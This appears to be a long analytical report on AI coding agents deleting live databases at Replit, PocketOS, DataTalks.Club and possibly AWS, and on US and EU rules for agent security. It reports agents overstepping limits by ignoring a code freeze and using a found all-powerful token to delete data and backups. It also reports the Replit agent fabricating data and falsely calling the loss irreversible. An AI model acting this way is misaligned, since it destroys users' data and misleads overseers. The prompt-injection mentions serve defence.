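Coding agents have also wiped out live databases while working for their own users, with no attacker or planted instructions, unlike in the attacks on Nx, Cline and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malware scanner or an injection filter would find nothing in such cases. The system that holds the data receives an ordinary command with a valid password and carries it out.

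### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service where people build and run programs, often by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that the app and its database both ran on Replit, and that Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should make no more changes. When he came back, the agent had erased the database, which Dhaka Stream reports held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. SFist (2025) adds that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

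Software companies can enforce a freeze by setting the repository to block changes until someone lifts the freeze. Lemkin imposed his with a sentence in a chat, which gave the agent a reason not to touch the database but did not restrict its access.

The agent's account of the damage was unreliable. Lemkin says it fabricated reports and user data. It also told him that nobody could reverse the deletion, but Replit recovered the data, and The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes. A user who believed the agent might have started over, or paid someone to rebuild records that were recoverable.

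The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which many reports repeated, is weak evidence about the cause. A model asked to explain a past action writes an explanation that fits the conversation, and it may have no better access to the cause than its reader does. A log of the commands the agent ran would be much more useful.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. The separation matters more because it protects live data even if the agent ignores a freeze. The planning mode would enforce Lemkin's request if it removes the agent's ability to make changes rather than just telling it not to.

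### Kiro and the disputed AWS interruption

Amazon disputes that AI caused a similar incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times report (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), describes a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a service that customers use to examine their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to employees cited in another copy of the report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. The engineers normally needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

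Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

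Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the interruption, as Amazon says. If the engineer's role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt to delete it would have produced an error message. The press account supports this, because the employees also said the permissions were too broad.

Even if the role was misconfigured, the AI's involvement may not have been a coincidence. An overly broad role does no harm until an engineer or agent uses it to delete something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer repairing a fault would delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent once in 1,000. The same misconfigured role would then lead to ten times as many interruptions with the agent. Amazon would need real figures of this kind to show that Kiro made no difference, and its reply contains none.

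The opposite explanation, that Kiro simply made a bad decision, is also incomplete, because a better model would still have left the same access role available to a tired engineer. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense under either explanation.

Neither account establishes whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, so either someone mistakenly approved the plan or someone had changed the default and nobody reviewed it. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the plan. The employee counted at least two outages, and the other reportedly involved a different Amazon tool. Amazon says that no second event affected AWS.

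A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over faults in Amazon's retail business. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article, that none involved AI-written code. Even if that is true, an agent could still have run a bad command.

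### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In the best-documented case from 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, have given detailed accounts. On 24 April the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found login details that did not match. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. A single request deleted the database in nine seconds.

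The agent also deleted the ordinary backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had already contacted lawyers and was writing while the data still seemed lost, so the post is not a neutral account. But in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the main events, including that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

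Crane complains that every Railway token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also offered tokens limited to a particular project or environment, though he concedes that it had not made the choice obvious. A limited token would have helped if Crane had needed it only for testing. But a token for managing the live site's web addresses has to reach the live project, so it could still have deleted the live volume unless Railway also limited which actions it allowed.

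Railway had already seen the same weakness cause a loss. A customer reported on its support forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, that a volume had been deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the website, but a deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo either kind.

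### Misreading a task, ignoring a limit and having no real limit

An accident of this kind can happen because the agent misunderstands what it is working on, because it disregards a stated limit, or because no technical control enforces the limit. In another case, from February 2026, the agent did not disregard any instruction, which helps to distinguish these faults.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata, the owner of the online course site DataTalks.Club, describes how the coding agent Claude Code destroyed his live site. He managed the site's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes computing resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". After he moved to a new computer without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began building duplicates. He asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from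 the old computer for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current list with the old one, and then told Terraform to destroy everything on the list. The old list covered the live site, including two and a half years of students' work.

| Case | Did the agent misunderstand? | Did it ignore a stated limit? | Did anything enforce a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unclear | Yes, the freeze | No |
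| Kiro | Unclear, but it judged deletion the best repair | None reported | No, the role was too broad |
| PocketOS | Apparently, since it took a live volume for a test one | Probably | No |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, it used the wrong list | No | No |

PocketOS's rule probably covered the deletion, but its wording leaves some doubt. In its later explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Deleting a storage volume is far more destructive than anything in Git, but it is not a Git command. A sensible reader would apply the rule anyway, as the agent did afterwards. Still, the people who write such rules have to foresee each dangerous action, and an agent can find one that nobody listed.

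Better training could reduce both misunderstandings and ignored instructions. The Replit case is a good argument for it, since a freeze is easy to understand. But good judgement by the model did not always prevent damage. Claude had advised the owner of DataTalks.Club to keep his new project separate from the existing site. He combined them anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and he blames himself for the loss.

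Nothing enforced a limit on the agent's actions in any of the four cases. An enforced limit would have made each damaging command fail, whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions or disobeyed them. Firms have little reason to write about a mistake they quietly fixed by restoring a backup, so these public cases can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

### Making a deletion hard to complete and easy to undo

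The usual first step is to keep test and live systems apart. The firm that makes appointment software would let its agent work on a copy of the program with invented patients, so that if the agent deleted the whole database, the firm would lose only an hour's work. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent got out of it by using a token it had found. The two systems therefore need different credentials, and those for the live system should be stored where the agent cannot search.

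Restricted credentials block that route only if they limit what an agent can do as well as where it can do it. A token for managing web addresses should allow only that. When a provider offers no such token, the firm can keep the broad one in a separate service that accepts only a few fixed requests. People paste tokens into files instead because it takes less work.

Delayed deletion helps even when the credentials are wrong. The provider marks the data as deleted, hides it and erases it two days later unless someone objects. This works without anyone having to predict what an agent might do, and it needs only some extra storage. At PocketOS it would have reduced the incident to a short interruption, because Crane noticed and contacted Railway within ten minutes. Two days can still be too short. If an agent deleted the dental firm's archive at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become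 final at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. The delay also does not protect against an agent that overwrites data, for example by moving every appointment an hour forward.

Backups protect against overwriting if the command that destroys the original data cannot also destroy the backups. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the visible backups vanished along with the database, and the owners relied on copies they did not know their providers had. AWS took 24 hours to restore DataTalks.Club's courses. Its owner now keeps more backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program builds a working database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. A small firm could do the same, and the nightly check would reveal a broken backup before anyone needed it.

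Some actions remain irreversible, such as sending money or emailing every patient, and a person should approve each of them. Approval prompts on developers' machines tend to wear people out, but irreversible actions should be rare enough for people to read each prompt properly. The prompt should also show what the action will affect. The owner of DataTalks.Club saw that the agent intended to run Terraform's destroy command, thought it logical and did not stop it. A list of the resources to be deleted, including the live database, would have been much harder to accept. He now reviews the agent's written plans and runs the commands himself.

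The approval must also come through a channel the agent can't use. Crane suggests that a provider could require the customer to type the name of the volume before deleting it. That stops a careless person, but an agent can type the name too. Crane's other suggestion, confirmation by text message or email, is better as long as the agent cannot read the messages.

### The October 2026 practices

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) have since published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), following incidents in which AI systems did not act as intended or authorized. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do things nobody told them to do, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It mainly addresses organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long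 tasks with little supervision. Its only guidance for other organizations is one sentence saying the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents.

The central term, "SI control incident", means an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker's planted text caused it, so the Cline compromise would not qualify. The Replit and PocketOS incidents fit the definition well. Whether the Kiro incident fits depends on whether an engineer approved the deletion. The DataTalks.Club incident probably doesn't fit, because the owner let the command run and had set no limit for the agent to break. A firm that used this definition to decide what to record could therefore overlook equally damaging accidents.

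Several of the practices would have helped in these cases. The agencies advise limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which fits an agent that finds a forgotten token in an unrelated file. They also recommend giving agents clear instructions about their limits, which Lemkin had done without success, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. Those would do little against a deletion that takes nine seconds unless the system can recognize and block the request automatically.

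The only recovery practice the agencies list is to verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume. That suits a laboratory, where the main worry is what the agent will do next. PocketOS needed its data back more urgently. The document mentions clean recovery baselines among the ordinary precautions it builds on, but a small firm would have to know that these include tested backups.

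In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, published on 3 December, the security executive Parnes (2026) objects that the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and responding to attacks, including a product that monitors AI agents, and could gain customers if companies feel exposed.

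The agencies did consider outsiders, so the criticism goes too far if it means they forgot them. They ask organizations to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) lists coordination with affected parties as the first of three reporting practices. But the practices are voluntary, and they depend on the organization running the agent knowing whom it has harmed. The car rental firms were customers of PocketOS, and many had probably never heard of Railway or known that a coding agent was involved. A reporting channel at the company that made the model would not have helped a rental clerk with customers waiting for cars.

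Those firms could have protected themselves a little without anyone else's cooperation. A rental office that saved the next few days' bookings every evening could still have handed over its cars on Saturday morning, and a dental clinic can save its appointments the same way.

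## United States guidance since 2024

The October 2026 practices for agents that exceed their instructions are one of several US attempts to address what NIST's 2024 profile left out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the profile, on 20 January 2025. NIST still lists the profile as final and is building newer projects on it. Those projects cover much of what the profile excluded, including AI systems in operation and agents used as development tools, but most are still drafts, outlines or plans.

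### The draft of SSDF 1.2

The SSDF update began with Executive Order 14306 of June 2025. NIST's duties under the order include updating the SSDF, setting up an industry consortium to demonstrate it, and adding guidance on patches to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls (NIST, 2025). NIST's only task under the order's AI heading was to make sure academic researchers could use existing datasets on cyber defence.

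Booth and colleagues published the draft on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to issue the final version by 31 March but missed that date. No final version appears to have come out since, so version 1.1 from 2022 still applies.

The draft is for software producers of any size and for organizations that buy software. Private companies don't have to follow it unless a contract with a customer requires it. One task in the draft is to put security requirements into agreements with suppliers, and the draft suggests having suppliers attest that they comply. A large chain of clinics could demand this of the firm that makes its appointment software, but a single clinic probably has too little bargaining power to do so.

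The main addition for customers is a practice on updates, PS.4. Booth and colleagues ask producers to test each release in conditions like those of their customers, release it in stages, provide a way to return to the previous version, and keep the update system reliable. The dental firm might send a new reminder program to five clinics and wait two days before sending it to the rest. If the reminders failed, only those five clinics would be affected, and they could return to the last version that worked.

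This goes further than the 2024 profile, because it makes the producer responsible for what happens as software reaches its users. It still leaves someone else to run the software. Staged releases also depend on everyone using the firm's release process, and the person who published the false version of Cline bypassed that process with a stolen token.

PS.4 also says that customers should preferably control their own updates. This would have helped with Plugin4Shell, since Claude Code and Codex installed new plugin versions without users' approval. But customers who can postpone updates will sometimes postpone a security fix, so the firm would need a way to mark urgent updates.

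The draft never mentions AI, or even the 2024 profile. Several of its lines apply to AI anyway:

- Only authorized "personnel, tools, and services" should have access to stored code (PS.1.1). A coding agent is a tool, so a firm should decide what it may open.
- Organizations should improve their development environments as they adopt new tools (PO.6.1, a new task). Adopting an agent would be a natural occasion.
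- Test environments should use live services as little as possible (PO.5.1). PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database.
- Firms should check whether third-party libraries have changed owners (PW.4.4, a new example). The same check would suit plugins and skills, whose repositories attackers have taken over.

Another new example recommends input formats that a program can easily validate. That works for a script that accepts only labels from a fixed list, but not for an assistant meant to accept whatever a patient writes.

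The draft also leaves unclear whether a new version of a model counts as an update under PS.4. If a vendor replaces the model on its servers, the dental firm's assistant may start answering differently even though the firm has released nothing. Testing, staged release and the ability to return to the previous version would be useful. A system producer could ask its vendor for them, but the draft contains no wording to cite in the request.

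A security specialist could write a decent policy for coding agents from these lines, but a small firm that had just bought its first agent probably couldn't, because doing so requires knowing which risks to look for.

### The demonstration project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is working with companies such as Google, Microsoft and GitLab to build example development pipelines that follow the SSDF. NIST (2026) released several parts of the accompanying guide on 24 March, including an updated introduction. NIST invited comments on a later version from 24 September to 9 November (*DevSecOps Practices*, 2026). DevSecOps combines development, security and operations. The guide describes one approach, and following it is optional.

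NIST asks organizations to maintain authorization controls, auditability and human oversight for what agents do as well as what they produce. This goes further than the 2024 profile, which relied on someone evaluating the source code. If the dental firm's agent tried to delete a file, authorization controls would determine whether it could, an audit log would record any deletion, and a person overseeing the agent would be able to stop it. NIST also calls for ways to trace models and the changes they make, which the profile did not recommend for AI-written code.

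The passage on agents is short and gives no settings. The guide's description of the pipeline is more practical, and there NIST recommends fixing each dependency to an identifier that cannot change, storing components in an internal repository and recreating build environments for every run. NIST also states that automated controls "should support, not replace, manual release authorization". By that standard, a person should have approved Cline's nightly release before it was published.

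The project does not specifically address machine-learning operations (training, deploying and monitoring models) or AI bills of materials, which list the models and data that went into a system. These exclusions matter little to a firm that only uses a coding agent. They matter more for the patient assistant, because the guide doesn't explain how to monitor the assistant's model for changes in behaviour or record which version each clinic is using.

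The examples also cover a different kind of software from most of the incidents. Nx, Cline and Codex are all open source, while NIST is starting with closed-source software that medium-sized and large enterprises build in the cloud. It may turn to open-source projects later. The first two examples use generative AI. NIST has announced a third example pipeline for agents, "Using Agentic SI", and says it will provide documentation as the project develops.

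### Control overlays and COSIS

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards against threats that include hostile attacks and human errors. Federal agencies have to apply controls from it to most of their systems, and many private organizations use it by choice. The controls are general because they are meant for every kind of system, and an overlay adapts them to one kind. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how people write an overlay. They select the relevant controls, modify them where the risks differ, add guidance, and fill in values left open in the catalogue, such as how often to repeat a check.

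NIST is developing a set of overlays for AI. It called the project COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, until 20 October 2026, when it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, to comply with the president's order on terminology. The project covers five uses of AI:

| Use case | An example from the dental firm | Published by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
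| Generative AI, such as an assistant | Answering patients' questions | Description in a concept paper |
| Predictive AI | Estimating which patients will miss appointments | Description and an annotated outline |
| A single agent | Fixing the reminder program | Description in a concept paper |
| Several agents working together | One agent writes a fix, another tests it and a third prepares the release | Description in a concept paper |
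| Controls for AI developers | The company that trained the assistant's model | Description in a concept paper |

The fifth use case will link the 2024 profile to the catalogue, so NIST could use the other four to fill the profile's gaps. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the concept paper from August 2025 and the predictive outline from January 2026, but no draft for agents. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and then proceed one use case at a time. At that pace, the agent overlays could take years.

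Predictive AI may have seemed a sensible place to start because it is older and simpler. A program that estimates missed appointments, for example, does not need to run commands or read bug reports from strangers. Coding agents can do both, so finishing the predictive AI overlay first will do little for firms that use them. Once the overlays are published, organizations will be free to use as much or as little of them as they like.

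NIST is also applying its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is voluntary and meant for organizations in general rather than for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), more than 6,500 people joined the community that helped prepare it, but some security professionals complained that it had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. This is a real omission, though a document this broad was unlikely to include detailed rules such as what an agent on a developer's laptop may open.

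### Least privilege for a coding agent

A firm can write a small overlay of its own without waiting for NIST's. The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks require. A coding agent is such a process, so the control already applies to it. But the developer who started the agent may need broad access, and a firm could easily conclude that the agent needs it too.

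The dental firm could adapt AC-6 in the four steps that NIST describes:

| Step | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Select | Choose AC-6 and its extension on reviewing privileges |
| Modify | Treat the agent as a separate user instead of as part of the developer's account |
| Add guidance | List what the agent may read, change, run and contact |
| Fill in values | Review the agent's access every month and let its tokens expire after eight hours |

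The result might read as follows. The agent works under its own account, in a temporary environment with one repository and no live data. It may read and change files there, run tests, install packages from the approved list and propose changes. It may not merge or publish changes, or write to any storage the release pipeline uses. If it needs anything else, a person can grant it for a single task, through a channel the agent cannot operate.

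Testers can check every part of this requirement by having the agent attempt a forbidden action and confirming that the attempt fails. They could not test an instruction to give agents "appropriate access" that way, and two honest auditors might disagree about whether a firm had followed it.

The clause about storage comes from the experience of Cline, whose triage agent had a restricted token but could still reach the cache. A quick audit might have found that Cline had applied least privilege. Most of the protection therefore comes from the added guidance, and its writers have to know how such attacks work. This is a good argument for having NIST write the guidance once, instead of leaving thousands of firms to find risks like the cache on their own.

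The temporary grants help with open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the necessary access beforehand, but they work only if requests are infrequent. If the agent needed twenty grants a day, its developer would soon approve them without reading them, as people do with other prompts.

Treating the agent as a separate user requires giving it an identity, meaning an account or credential that other systems recognize as the agent's own. Without one, an investigator can't tell the agent's changes from the developer's. A separate identity also lets the firm cancel the agent's access without locking out the developer. NIST's cybersecurity centre has begun work on this and, in February 2026, published a non-binding concept paper on the identity and authorization of software agents.

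Identity becomes harder to manage when agents start other agents. If the dental firm's agent creates three helpers and one of them deletes a file, the log should show which helper did it, which agent created that helper and which person started the first agent. No helper should have more access than the agent that created it. Even perfect records would not stop an injection, because identifying an agent does not make it less likely to follow a malicious bug report.

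### Adapting existing controls or writing new ones

In March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, sent NIST a comment titled *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). FDD argues that the United States has one of the most mature cybersecurity systems in the world and needs to update it for software that acts on its own. It maintains that most failures involving agents are "authority failures", in which someone allowed an agent to do what it should never have been able to do.

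FDD gives no figures for that claim, but it fits the four cases of damaged live systems, none of which enforced a limit on what the agent could do. If the agent's authority is the main problem, the case for adapting existing controls is strong. Access control, logging and separate environments are old subjects with tested methods. Many organizations also have staff who know how to apply SP 800-53 and check the results, and they would have to start again with an entirely new framework.

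Adapting the catalogue can also be quick. President Trump signed Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, and NIST released its revised controls on patches and updates on 27 August. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* quotes a NIST official as saying that the institute could now issue such updates rapidly. The method is therefore probably not what delayed the agent overlays. Their subject is harder, and the patch controls were backed by a presidential order.

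FDD also identifies assumptions in the old documents that no longer hold. NIST's guide to engineering secure systems, SP 800-160, assumes that software does what its programmers specified. An agent's behaviour can vary, so passing a test once is weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. FDD wants NIST to add tests for prompt injection and tool misuse to its assessment procedures, and to have agencies repeat those tests after significant changes to a model.

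FDD is right that the 2024 profile does not cover how agents are run. Its complaint about serious gaps in supply-chain controls for model weights and training data is less convincing, because most of the tasks the profile added deal with those subjects.

A few problems do seem to need new rules. For example, supply-chain controls cannot detect a malicious instruction written in plain English inside a correctly signed skill. FDD cites an analysis that found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700 on one marketplace, or roughly one in 13. That share is far higher than in the larger collection Trent described, so the risk seems to depend heavily on where a firm gets its skills. As Villa argued, the SSDF's secure coding practice also needs new wording for agents.

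The most useful new rule FDD recommends is "least agency", which it takes from OWASP. It limits how much an agent may do without asking, whereas least privilege limits what the agent can reach. The dental firm's agent might legitimately need permission to delete old test databases, but under least agency it would still propose a list and wait for approval. This is a small extension of an old principle, and NIST could add it to an overlay without writing a new framework.

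FDD also suggests a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts from outcomes that must never happen. The dental firm might decide that no agent may erase both the patients' records and their backups. It would then look for every way this could happen and block each one. This is more manageable than predicting every mistake an agent might make, but the firm can only block the ways it knows about. FDD acknowledges this limit and also recommends monitoring.

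NIST would do best to adapt the existing controls, add a few rules about agents' independence and the text they read, and publish something soon. FDD asks for interim guidance for agencies that cannot wait for the finished overlays. Even a page of requirements like those for the dental firm's agent would improve on the concept paper. FDD would make such requirements compulsory for companies that sell to the government by writing them into federal purchasing rules.

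### AI-discovered flaws and the strain on patching

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the most capable models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order requires agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The examination covers a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses, so it would not reveal that a car rental company's software supplier had left a token with unrestricted permissions where an agent could find it.

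The order also responds to a problem that affects firms with no AI in their products. Models can now find flaws in old software quickly, as Claude did in the libraries it helped to verify, and someone has to repair each flaw, test the repair and install it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm can install 20 fixes a month and normally receives 15. If AI tools raise the number it receives to 40, its backlog grows by 20 every month, and attackers with similar tools can look for the flaws it hasn't fixed. Staged releases make each fix safer but slower to install. The order gave the Treasury and other agencies until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for 2027. Many firms decide what to repair first using the National Vulnerability Database,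 NIST's public catalogue of known flaws. The database was the subject of an inquiry in August 2026, and any backlog there would give those firms less information about which fixes are urgent when they have more to install.

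## European rules for the whole life of a product

A software company can ignore the voluntary US guidance unless a customer writes it into a contract. European Union laws apply to the product itself, so companies from any country that sell software in the EU will have to meet security requirements before the sale and keep repairing flaws for years afterwards. The broadest of these laws is the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Little of it is about AI, but it covers much of the software that AI models write or run inside.

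### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act applies to hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It leaves out some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name.

A manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks and use the assessment at every stage from planning to maintenance. The detailed requirements include secure default settings, protection against unauthorized access, and processing only the data that the product needs. Several of these apply readily to AI assistants. For example, a manufacturer would find it hard to justify default settings that let an assistant search every customer's records.

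Manufacturers must also make sure that third-party components, including free ones, do not compromise the product. The Act suggests checking a component's update history, looking it up in vulnerability databases or testing it. For packages that an agent recommends, the update history is the better check, since databases miss new malware. The Act also requires a software bill of materials, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, and the PromptMink attackers hid their malware one level below those.

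After release, the manufacturer has to test the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about those it has fixed. These duties last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If they had applied to the coding agents affected by Plugin4Shell, Anthropic would have had to tell the public about the flaw, which it fixed without mentioning it in its release notes. Google could not have left Gemini CLI unpatched during the support period just because it was retiring the product.

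The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The EU's online law database marks the Act as changed, but both start dates still stand. The European Commission repeated them in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

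The reporting duty also covers products already on sale. The other duties apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Adding an AI assistant to an old program would probably count as a substantial modification, because it adds new functions and gives attackers a new way in. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, such a change would not require the manufacturer to make the whole of an older product comply.

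### A flaw in an accounting program

Suppose a Spanish company with 30 employees sells an accounting program that customers install on their own computers. A coding agent wrote the part that imports invoices. The program also has an assistant that answers questions about the accounts, using a model that another firm runs on its own servers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in March 2028, a customer sends the company solid evidence that criminals have used a doctored invoice file to break in through a flaw in the code the agent wrote.

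The company now has to send three reports:

| Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | An early warning, naming the EU countries where the company knows the program is available |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | General information about the flaw and the attack, and what the company and its users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attackers |

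The company sends its reports through a single online platform, which delivers each one to Spain's designated response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by 14 September 2026. The company must also notify affected customers and, where appropriate, all its customers.

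Because the company markets the program, it has the same duties whether an agent or an employee wrote the faulty code. The agent's vendor has no duty under the Act to repair the program or report the attack.

The 24-hour deadline applies only when there is evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A demonstration by researchers, such as EchoLeak, would not trigger it, although the company would still have to repair the flaw. Severe incidents must be reported separately, with the same first two deadlines. These incidents include any event that could put malicious code into a product, so a commercial manufacturer would have to report a poisoned release like those of Nx. The early warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act, which implies that some accidents count too. A company might therefore have to report an agent that destroyed customers' data by mistake.

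### The model on someone else's servers

Responsibility is harder to settle if the attack goes through the assistant. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions, which the assistant follows, sending the customer's bank details to a stranger.

The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed it or had it developed. The assistant cannot work without the model, but the model belongs to another firm. The consultancy Thomas Murray says the Commission's guidance distinguishes a manufacturer's own remote processing from outside services, which require the same care as other third-party components. The Spanish company therefore must assess the risks of relying on the model and reduce them within its own program, for example by preventing the assistant from sending anything to a new address.

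The model's vendor may have no duties under the Act for this service. If the vendor notices that criminals are exploiting the model through accounting programs, the Act does not clearly oblige it to tell the Spanish company, and the company's deadline starts running only when the company finds out. The company's contract should therefore require the vendor to warn it of such exploitation and to notify it of changes to the model, though a small customer of a large AI company may not be able to negotiate either term.

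The same model could fall within the Act's scope as part of another product. If its vendor also sells a coding agent that developers install and that depends on the model, the model service looks like part of the vendor's own product. The vendor would then have to count planted instructions among the agent's risks.

The Act also requires products to go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and it calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. This rule is difficult to apply to assistants because every language model is known to follow planted instructions sometimes, and a strict reading might prohibit selling any of them. A manufacturer could argue that this vulnerability is not exploitable in an assistant with no way to send data out. That argument is much weaker for an assistant with free access to email, so the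 rule gives manufacturers a reason to add downstream controls.

Delivering the software through a browser makes a bigger difference than any of this. Orrick reports that software regularly falls outside the Act if it runs remotely and users only access it. The Spanish company could therefore avoid most of these duties by offering the same program as a website. Another EU law, NIS 2, covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies. A 30-person company might fall under neither law, although data protection rules would still apply.

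### Open-source components and development tools

If the flaw were in a free library instead of the agent's code, the Spanish company would still have to report the attack and protect its customers. It would also have to tell the library's maintainers and share any fix it wrote. Volunteers who publish a library without making money from it have no duties as manufacturers. Organizations that support such projects over the long term, which the Act calls open-source software stewards, need a security policy and have limited reporting duties, but cannot be fined.

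This division is fair to volunteers but leaves some practical uncertainty. Orrick notes that software can count as commercial even when users pay nothing, for instance if its maker uses it to earn money from other services. A free coding agent that sends users to a paid model might therefore count as commercial. A company that offers free and paid versions of the same open-source program has only a steward's duties for the free one, even if the two are almost identical.

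The Act also does little to regulate manufacturers' own use of coding agents. Its requirements do not cover the security of a company's whole network, and the Commission's guidance does not count build pipelines as part of the product. Manufacturers must use their risk assessment in development and production, so an authority could ask whether a company had considered what its agent might do. But the Act does not require the company to keep its publishing keys away from that agent. If an attacker used the agent to put malicious code in a release, the company would have to report the incident.

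### The AI Act and product liability

The EU's AI Act has its own cybersecurity requirement, in Article 15, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or results, including through tampered training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

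An assistant that answers questions about a company's accounts would not normally be high-risk. If the Spanish company added a feature that scored private customers' creditworthiness, it probably would be. Both laws would then set cybersecurity requirements for the product. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection. It must still meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. Orrick expects the Commission may issue guidance on how the two laws fit together.

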